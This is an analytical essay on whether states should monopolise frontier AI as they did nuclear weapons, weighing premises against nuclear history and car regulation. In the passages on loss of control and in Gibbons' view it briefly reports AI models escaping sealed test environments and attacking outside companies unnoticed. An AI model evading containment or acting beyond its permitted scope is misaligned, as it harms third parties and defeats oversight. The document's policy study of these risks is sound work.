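# Should governments monopolise powerful AI as they did nuclear weapons?

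## The argument for a state monopoly and the terms it uses

Only states may own nuclear weapons. Governments place far fewer limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and private companies build the models, own them and sell access to them. In 2026 several writers asked why the law should treat the two so differently when people in the AI industry compare them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likens current models to cars, aircraft and drugs, but accepts that later ones may come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material. The former US diplomat Ivo Daalder bases his case for state ownership on that remark in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should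 not stay in private hands.

This reasoning, if followed fully, leads to a state monopoly, in which only the government may own a technology, even if contractors build or operate it. Nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or industry to state ownership, is a smaller step. A state that bought one AI company and let the others keep operating would have nationalised that company without gaining a monopoly.

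### Frontier AI and its dangers

In late 2026 a handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, according to The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Some developers, including several Chinese ones, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

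A developer also needs compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run a model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, including compute, data and specialised staff, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can therefore build a frontier model, but far more could run a stolen or published copy.

The case for a monopoly rests mainly on four dangers, one of which is cyberattack. Models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview, a model from his own company, settled the matter by showing that frontier models could disrupt finance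 and critical infrastructure. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, since the same skill can be used to find a flaw and to repair it.

Amodei thinks biological weapons may prove harder to manage because the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender and a disaster could be much larger. The fear is that a model could supply the expertise that people with a motive for mass murder have so far lacked. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Failing to rule out this help is weaker than having evidence of it, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say how much material obstacles would still hinder novices.

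Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had left sealed test environments and attacked outside companies. Daalder gives these episodes great weight. Neither episode fully meets the definition, but both companies learned what their models had done only afterwards.

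The remaining danger is a seizure of power, in which someone uses AI to take control of a country and keep it. Amodei describes a government whose automated drone army obeys unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. He also cites the East India Company, a private firm that acquired some of the powers of a state. This danger does not clearly support a state monopoly, because the state is one of the parties that might seize power.

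Frontier AI is also dual-use, meaning it has civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, whose case for nationalisation The Business Times summarises, treat this as a reason to handle it like nuclear technology, which yields both electricity and bombs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also lists dual use as a similarity between the two. The technology writer M.G. Siegler objects that an atom bomb has no purpose except destruction and perhaps deterrence, while AI has good uses too. He is comparing AI with the bomb alone, whereas the others compare it with nuclear technology as a whole. A monopoly on warheads deprives the public of little, but a monopoly on frontier AI would put the government in charge of a tool with many peaceful uses.

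### The four premises

The argument for monopoly has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm that frontier AI could do is catastrophic and irreversible.
2. Rules cannot make private holders safe enough.
3. A government can enforce a monopoly.
4. The state is a safer holder than the alternatives.

Conclusion: only the state should own frontier AI.

The conclusion needs all four, and many people who share the fear in premise 1 reject one of the others.

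Premise 1 is the reason ordinary law might not suffice. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that these remedies work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe that threatens humanity. We have only forecasts of how likely such a catastrophe is, many of them from insiders. Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at 25%, and Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors reportedly warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither is a measurement, and companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Premise 1 would fail if society could absorb and repair the worst damage that frontier AI could realistically do.

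Premise 2 would fail if testing, inspection and licensing reduced the risk from private developers to a level the public would accept from the state. (Licensing means that a private party needs the government's permission before it makes, owns or sells something.) Supporters of a monopoly doubt that rules can do this, because a company that slows down for safety falls behind competitors that do not. Common Dreams presents Anthropic's spending commitments as a powerful incentive against any pause. The company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable.

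Binding rules, however, have hardly been tried. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures were still voluntary at the start of 2026. The failures of voluntary restraint are therefore little evidence of what a regulator with real powers could achieve. The Common Dreams article ultimately calls for licensing, independent testing and a legal power to halt dangerous work, all of which leave the companies in private hands. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) likewise finds the nuclear comparison reasonable and uses it to argue for regulation.

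Premise 3 would fail if capable models kept circulating, or foreign developers kept making them, despite one government's ban. The Business Times raises this objection by comparing AI with uranium. Uranium is physical, so guards can fence a reactor and inspectors can notice a diversion, but AI is code and know-how that has already spread across universities, open repositories and national borders. The objection seems decisive for models that anyone can already download. It is weaker for the next generation of frontier models, which have yet to be built and need more compute than most organisations can afford. Advanced chips may therefore serve as a choke point, a scarce input that a government can monitor or withhold, as enriched uranium does for bombs. Amodei wants democracies to use chips in this way, and he credits US export controls with much of the American lead over China.

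In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith defends premise 4 by arguing that a government that a private force can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. He therefore thinks it unreasonable to expect any government to leave a weapon of that power with a company. DT Next's *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World’s Weirdest Men?* (2026) appeals instead to accountability, since voters can at least remove a government. It imagines that the heads of Boeing and Lockheed had controlled the nuclear arsenal at the start of the Cold War.

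But they can do so only while elections work, and control of powerful AI might help a government subvert those elections. Amodei, who admittedly runs a company that a state monopoly would dispossess, worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. State ownership also does not by itself divide power among several people. The US president can order a nuclear launch alone, as War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit that authority. Premise 4 would fail if a state monopoly on frontier AI increased the danger of a seizure of power by more than it reduced the other dangers.

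### From liability to monopoly

"Government control" covers several powers that a state can hold separately. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, with a familiar technology as an example of each.

| Step | What the government does | Familiar technology |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Lets anyone make or own the thing, and makes those who cause harm answer for it | Hammers |
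| Inspection | Checks things in private hands and orders repairs | Cars, in countries with regular roadworthiness tests |
| Approval before release | Forbids sale until the product passes tests | Prescription drugs |
| Deciding on uses | Lays down what private owners may use the thing for | Radio transmitters, where each frequency band has its permitted purposes |
| Operating | Runs the thing with its own staff | Air traffic control in the United States |
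| Owning | Holds the property, while private firms may operate it or own rivals | Railway track in much of Europe |
| Monopoly | Forbids anyone else to own the thing | Nuclear weapons |

Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* imagines that the hammer has just been invented and critics demand a licence for every buyer. In that story, society does better by selling hammers freely and prosecuting assault. Makers can also be held liable. Kalash (2026) explains in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a new EU directive brings software, including AI systems, under a no-fault liability regime. Requiring approval before release takes more time. According to Amodei's figures, a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process, which is longer than today's AI chatbots have been on the market.

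State ownership does not always bring state control or a monopoly. OODA Loop describes, and opposes, a model in which the federal government would own the infrastructure and the private sector would operate it. A state can also hold shares in a company without directing it, which R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* classes as "soft" nationalisation. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) calls for public ownership and operation of what those two companies sell. That would still not be a monopoly, because other companies could keep building their own models.

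A government that moves up the scale may become less effective at using the controls lower down. Kalash warns that a state with a share in an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or hold it liable, because the state would be its shareholder, customer and regulator at once. This gives people who want strict inspection a reason to be wary of state ownership.

Governments also have to choose between controlling particular uses of a technology and controlling the technology as a whole. The Spectator Australia contrasts electricity, which governments regulate as an input to each industry, with atomic energy, which the United States placed under a single commission in 1946 for both military and civilian purposes. Frontier AI resembles electricity in the breadth of its uses and, if premise 1 holds, atomic energy in the size of the harm it could cause. Much of the disagreement over monopoly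 is about which resemblance should count for more.

### The counter-argument and the cases

Opponents of a monopoly point out that cars and guns kill far more people every year than nuclear weapons do, yet private individuals can own both under regulation. They argue that a high death toll has never been enough to justify state ownership, so the dangers of AI alone don't justify it either.

This report tests the premises against nine cases. Nuclear weapons, the model for the argument, are used to test premises 3 and 4 because they show what a government had to control to keep its monopoly and how safe the weapons were in its hands. Cars and guns are used to test premises 1 and 2. Both cause many deaths in private hands, usually a few at a time, and countries that let citizens own guns still withhold heavier weapons. Encryption is used to test premise 3 because a government tried to contain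 software.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, over who decides how the military may use the company's models, tests premise 4. Proposals for a single government AI project test premise 4 as well, and also premise 3, because such a project would have to keep its models from rivals and thieves. Proposals for public ownership of AI companies test premise 4 because the state would have a conflict of interest as both owner and regulator. Aircraft certification tests premise 2 by showing how safe private firms can become under a strict regulator. The AI laws of 2026 also test premise 2, by showing how much of that regulator's power governments have so far claimed over AI.

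## Nuclear weapons: how the state monopoly was built and what it achieved

The US Army built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War through a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. When the war ended, the army held the factories, the uranium and the bomb parts, and no statute specified who should own them in peacetime. Congress responded with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which took effect on 1 January 1947. The state already owned nearly everything, so the Act created the American monopoly by barring new entrants rather than by seizing property.

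Congress argued mostly about which part of the state should be in charge. War Department lawyers drafted the first bill, which would have let serving officers run the new agency and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaching its secrecy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a rival bill that put five full-time civilians at the head of the agency, which became the Act. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which broke in February 1946, led Congress to make the bill's secrecy rules much stricter before passing it.

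### What the 1946 Act reserved for the government

The Act made the new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the owner of all fissionable material in the country. This meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission judged capable of releasing large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. Anyone who already held some had to give it up for compensation. Miners could still own and sell uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it had left the ground.

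The Commission also became the sole owner of plants that make fissionable material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. This rule also barred private nuclear power stations, because a reactor fuelled with uranium creates plutonium as it runs. A separate section made it a crime to make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority. Even the armed forces could receive bombs only on the president's order.

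The Act banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissionable material. It cancelled existing patents of this kind and compensated their holders. It also let the Commission force the owners of other important atomic patents to license them for a reasonable royalty.

The Act also created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered everything about the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power, unless the Commission chose to release it. The restriction applied wherever the information came from, so the law would have forbidden a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from textbooks to share it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

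Illegally making or holding fissionable material carried up to five years in prison. Passing on Restricted Data carried up to ten years if the offender had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help another country, and up to twenty if the offender intended either. If the offender meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death.

The Commission employed few of the people who did the work. On the day it took over, the programme had about 38,000 contractor employees and 4,000 civilian government employees. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide ran enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the bombs. These contractors worked on government property with government material and could not sell the product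 to anyone else. Because the monopoly rested on ownership, a government that copied it for frontier AI could take ownership of the model weights and data centres while today's AI companies kept their engineers and worked under contract.

A government that hires contractors to run its weapons plants depends on them to report what happens there. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a government factory in Colorado that made plutonium cores for warheads, over suspected environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor, later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. State ownership had not prevented the violations, and another government agency had to stop them.

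### How private firms entered the industry

The 1946 Act made almost no provision for civilian nuclear power, and within a few years that looked like a mistake. President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses of the atom, and in 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies build, own and run reactors under licence from the Commission. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. A 1964 law let companies own the fuel too, and in 1998 the government privatised its uranium enrichment company. Unauthorised possession of an atomic weapon remained illegal and now carries a prison sentence of at least 25 years.

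| | Under the 1946 Act | Under later law |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Government only | Government only |
| Plants that make fissionable material | The government owns them and contractors may run them | Private firms may own them under licence |
| Fissionable material | The government owns all of it | Private firms may own it under licence |
| Power reactors | No private ones in practice | Private firms may own them under licence |
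| Patents | None for weapons or for making fissionable material | None for weapons |
| Information | Restricted Data | Restricted Data, with access permits for firms that need them |

Private firms were slow to enter the industry because several research reactors had had accidents and companies feared claims that could ruin them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which capped their liability and promised public money for victims beyond what insurance would cover. Private ownership thus rested partly on a state guarantee. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and critics thought it neglected regulation in favour of promotion. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulation of civilian plants to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

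American law ended up with a state monopoly on one product and licences for the rest of the industry. Copying this for AI requires a similar dividing line, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that there isn't one. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, whereas a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This makes the nuclear distinction a little too sharp, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long the operator runs the uranium through them, which is why governments have argued for two decades over Iran's enrichment plants. But the difference between uranium enriched to 4% for reactors and 90% for bombs is measurable, and nobody has yet found an equivalent measurement for AI.

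### The plans for international ownership

An American statute could not stop other countries from building a bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, published a plan by a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who later became the AEC's first chairman. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium mines and own every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries would keep only the safer activities, such as research with small reactors, under licence from the authority.

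The consultants' reasoning bears on premise 2, the claim that rules cannot make other holders safe enough. They doubted that inspectors could police enrichment plants in national hands. If countries could legally own such plants, only the owner's intentions would separate a fuel programme from a weapons programme. A ban on ownership is easier to check than a ban on misuse, because if only the authority could own a plant, the discovery of a national one would prove a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its soil would alarm the others without gaining a decisive lead.

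Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, toughened it by adding guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out afterwards. The talks continued until 1948 without agreement.

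*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which try to explain this failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the growing hostility of the early Cold War, states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. The Soviet suspicion had some basis, since the plan would have frozen Soviet work while the United States still had its weapons. But better terms probably would not have satisfied Stalin, whose bomb programme was already well under way.

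Zaidi and Dafoe nonetheless find it encouraging that, between 1944 and 1951, leading statesmen and scientists seriously discussed ideas that would have sounded naive a few years earlier or later. Hatz concludes from this that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable, even if most of them fail.

### What replaced them: a treaty and inspectors

Governments settled for national ownership with international inspection, the arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants had distrusted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not run them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards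 disarmament. All other members promised to accept inspection and never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 states have joined.

Inspection works like an audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. IAEA staff then weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the totals with the plant's records. They aim to notice quickly if roughly enough material for one bomb has gone missing, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

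An audit of declared material can miss a plant that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret weapons programme. The agency responded with a voluntary additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. The agency still cannot punish violations, but it can report them to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

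The NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed partly because it required the strongest countries to give up so little. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers hold similar views on what would make their rivalry stable.

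### The record in numbers

The bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. Britain followed in 1952, partly because the secrecy rules of the 1946 Act had cut it off from a project it had contributed to.

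Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 would have them within a decade. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to roughly 12,000, most of them American or Russian.

These figures describe two different monopolies. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. States as a group have kept the bomb from everyone else for eighty years, and no company, terrorist group or private person has ever detonated one. The argument over whether a government should monopolise frontier AI within its own country depends on this longer record. But the speed with which the United States lost its monopoly suggests that controlling a technology at home gives a government no lasting lead over foreign rivals.

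Private groups have tried to acquire nuclear weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, bought a sheep station in Australia in 1993 and looked for uranium there. It never came close to building a bomb, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas it could make itself. The most serious leak to private traders came from inside a state programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of commercial suppliers until it was exposed in 2004.

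How much the treaty helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine is disputed. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval published in Russian and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarised in Romanian, gives much of the credit to pressure and expense. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their programmes after the United States threatened to withdraw military support, and Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure and built it.

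### Harm done by the states that held the weapons

Premise 4 also depends on what states did with the weapons they held. Nuclear states have exploded more than 2,000 devices in tests, over 500 of them above ground. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers predicted. Fallout covered inhabited islands downwind and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died within months.

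American testing in Nevada also exposed people across the United States to radioactive iodine, which collects in milk and then in the thyroid gland. Government-commissioned scientists later estimated that this would cause about 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, with a range of 11,000 to 212,000. The range is wide because researchers had to reconstruct doses decades afterwards. Most people survive this cancer, so far fewer would die.

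The victims had little recourse. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah found that the government had negligently failed to warn and monitor people downwind of the tests, and awarded damages to ten of the first 24 plaintiffs. An appeals court reversed the judgment three years later because the law shields the government from lawsuits over policy decisions of this kind. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1990, nearly four decades after the Nevada tests began. A private company that had spread the same fallout would not have had this immunity. Any assessment of Premise 4 has to account for the fact that moving a dangerous technology to the state can remove the ordinary legal remedy for harm.

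The weapons have also come close to exploding by accident. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each more than 200 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Defenders of the design reply that the switch was there for this purpose and worked. Both are right, but few people would accept having only one switch prevent a bomb of that size from exploding.

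Afterwards the government improved its safeguards by fitting weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a bomb from arming without authorisation. According to Klyman and Piliero, the Americans also shared this technology with the Soviet Union, reasoning that each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks.

### Monopoly, deterrence or luck

The eighty-one years without nuclear war are only partial evidence for state ownership. The monopoly explains why no private group has used a bomb, but not why the states that had thousands of them held back.

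In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby observes that atom bombs fell on cities only while one country had them, and that nobody used them once retaliation was possible. He suggests that a somewhat stronger China might likewise make the AI competition more stable. His observation is thin evidence for a general rule, since it rests on two bombings in one week at the end of a world war, but it does point to deterrence as a separate cause of restraint. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth explains the usual theory of deterrence with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both would do better by cooperating. Betrayal is rational in a single round, but over repeated rounds the players can settle into restraint because each knows the other can hit back. Kluth doubts that AI allows this kind of stability. He prefers the strategist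 Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol, where the danger is that a provocation or a mistake gets out of hand.

The Cold War had many near-disasters. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American planners prepared to invade the island without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces there, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, recounts how a Soviet warning system reported in September 1983, with its highest level of confidence, that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval cites near-disasters like those of 1962 to argue that the record of avoiding nuclear war owes a good deal to chance.

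State ownership of nuclear weapons probably helped deterrence, because a threat of retaliation works best against a few known owners with cities to lose. With hundreds of private owners, there would have been more chances for a mistake and fewer people whom a threat could deter. The monopoly therefore deserves some indirect credit for the absence of nuclear war since 1945, though nobody can rerun the Cold War to find out how much. Those 81 years included several narrow escapes, so they are weak evidence that states are safe holders and offer no reassurance about the next 81.

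### What made the monopoly enforceable

The government tried to control both the knowledge of how to build a bomb and the material needed to build one. It largely failed to control the knowledge. Soviet spies had the design before the war ended. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and in under three years they produced a design that experts considered workable.

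The courts tested the secrecy rules in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the information was still Restricted Data, and a federal judge blocked publication. Six months later a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter that contained much of the same material. The government dropped its case and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

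None of these leaks gave a private group a bomb, because the material is much harder to get than the idea. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and separating it takes a large plant, special equipment and a lot of electricity. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on the two sites that made uranium and plutonium, and about 4% on Los Alamos. Fissile material (the modern term for what the 1946 Act called fissionable) was therefore an excellent choke point. It comes from a few conspicuous factories, gives off radiation that detectors can pick up, and can't be copied, so each bomb needs its own supply.

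It also helped that there was no nuclear industry in 1946 with shareholders, customers and lobbyists to resist the Act. Ordinary buyers also had no use for warheads, so there was no large black market to suppress.

Frontier AI shares one of these features, since its developers depend on scarce chips. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks that governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as past nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on compute, but they set out the limits. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find it harder to detect a hidden store of them. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, through theft or publication, also has the finished product and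 can copy it without limit, which is not possible with a stolen warhead. It remains unclear how far governments can contain software, and the history of encryption is a more direct test of that.

The other circumstances are missing for AI. Private firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, by Klyman and Piliero's count, and the firms' products have hundreds of millions of users. A government that wanted a monopoly now would have to take over a working industry against the wishes of its owners and many of its customers. The AEC never had to do that. The nuclear case therefore supports only a conditional version of premise 3, that a state can enforce a monopoly for decades if it controls a physical input that nobody can do without. AI meets that condition while a model is being trained, but much less so once the weights exist.

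### How scholars judge the comparison with AI

Most specialists who have examined the analogy think it is misleading as a template. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for policy to rest on the comparison. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that treating AI as if it could do the sudden damage of a nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing attitudes that made the arms race so dangerous.

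The *Foreign Affairs* essay objects instead that the analogy credits the nuclear order with successes that are still in dispute. It also notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. In Digi24's summary, the recent escapes of models from test environments alarmed Washington but were too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure for oversight. The history of the 1946 Act supports this, since Congress passed it within a year of the bombings. Without such an event, an AI monopoly would have to win support based on forecasts.

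Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, applies the analogy to control over the weapons themselves. American nuclear planners use the word "surety" for the requirement that weapons stay safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody can steal them or launch them by accident. AI companies, by contrast, earn money by distributing their product as widely and quickly as possible. AI agents can also escape by their own actions, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026, whereas warheads cannot. Gibbons thinks that models as dangerous as some experts claim would deserve the same surety as warheads, but she doubts that anyone can achieve it.

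Gibbons also compares the checks on the people in charge. Congress can impeach a president, the cabinet can declare him unfit and officers can refuse an illegal launch order, whereas the head of an AI company answers to investors. This comparison supports premise 4, although she concedes that there are questions about how well these safeguards work in practice. Impeachment takes weeks at best, and a president under attack might have minutes to decide. She calls for oversight and regulation that bind every developer and for delayed release of the most capable models, but she does not conclude that the state should own AI.

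Hatz is more sympathetic to the analogy than most. She accepts the differences that critics list, including AI's intangible form, the speed of its progress, the dominance of private companies and the lack of agreement about its risks, but argues that researchers can learn from the comparison without copying the policy. They can use deterrence theory to describe rivalry between AI powers precisely, learn from the Baruch Plan to be wary of proposals that lock in one country's lead, and draw on the boldness of the 1940s to discuss a wider range of ideas. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to extending the monopoly to AI, because that argument depends on the two technologies being alike in the ways that made the nuclear monopoly work.

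The studies of domestic regulation in her review are among the most optimistic. They examine what AI regulators could learn from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, and they recommend practices such as requiring developers to show in advance that their risks stay below a fixed limit. Both agencies oversee private companies, and these researchers most want to borrow from the licensed nuclear industry that grew up after 1954.

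## Cars: more than a million deaths a year under private ownership

Cars are a familiar example of a dangerous machine that governments leave in private hands, and almost nobody proposes that only the state should own them. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, or about 3,200 a day, according to the World Health Organization release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). At that rate, traffic kills as many people in five to ten weeks as the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed by the end of 1945.

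One argument against a state monopoly on AI compares its death toll with that of cars, which kill more than a million people a year. If a high death toll justified state ownership, governments would have taken over cars long ago. Instead, they let almost any adult own one and regulate how cars are built, sold and driven. Frontier AI has so far killed far fewer people, so on this reasoning the case for monopolising it is even weaker.

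More than half of the people who die on the roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, so the deaths can't be excused on the grounds that drivers accept the risk. Crashes are also the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29. The fire-protection engineer Wittasek (2026) points out in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* that 7,080 of the people killed on US roads in 2024 were on foot. Governments let private owners impose a deadly risk on people who gain nothing from those owners' cars.

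The comparison slightly understates the harm from nuclear weapons, because the 1945 death toll leaves out cancers caused by weapons tests. The number of these cancers is uncertain. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns against the weapons, estimated that atmospheric tests would eventually cause 2.4 million cancer deaths. That is about as many people as die on the roads in two years, but spread over many decades, so cars still kill far more people in an ordinary year.

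### Where the deaths occur

The 21% in WHO's headline is the fall in deaths per head between 2011 and 2025. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, the road-safety charity iRAP notes in *WHO new data*, while the world added more than a billion vehicles. Low- and middle-income countries have about 60% of the vehicles but 92% of the deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). That is nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as in rich countries.

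People can own cars privately in nearly all these countries, so private ownership cannot explain the gap. Poorer countries have more motorcycles, more dangerous roads, fewer trauma hospitals and less enforcement of traffic law. WHO reports a 36% drop in deaths in its European region and a 17% rise in its African region. The same machine under the same form of ownership can be several times as deadly in one place as in another. This counts against premise 2, the claim that rules cannot make private holders safe enough. It also means that rules do little without a state that can enforce them.

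The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles travelled (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). For the first half of 2026 it estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 (Fox 32 Chicago, *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*, 2026). Annual deaths rose from 32,744 in 2014 to 43,230 in 2021 before falling again. The United States is also among six countries where deaths of pedestrians and vehicle occupants rose between 1990 and 2023, according to a Lancet Public Health study described in Fortune (2026).

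### How governments control private cars

Drivers need a licence, which American states issue after a test and can take away. Registration links each car to an owner through its number plate, so police can trace it after a crash. Almost every American state also makes owners carry insurance, as Britain has done since 1930. Insurance pays victims whom the driver could not afford to compensate. Insurers also charge bad drivers more, because they can use records of millions of crashes to work out who is likely to crash next.

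Car makers answer to a different set of rules. NHTSA publishes safety standards for brakes, seat belts, airbags and much else, and it is illegal to sell a new car that fails them. But the agency does not inspect a model before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that its own cars comply, and NHTSA later buys some from dealers and tests them. (European governments approve each type of car before sale, which is closer to how aircraft regulators work.)

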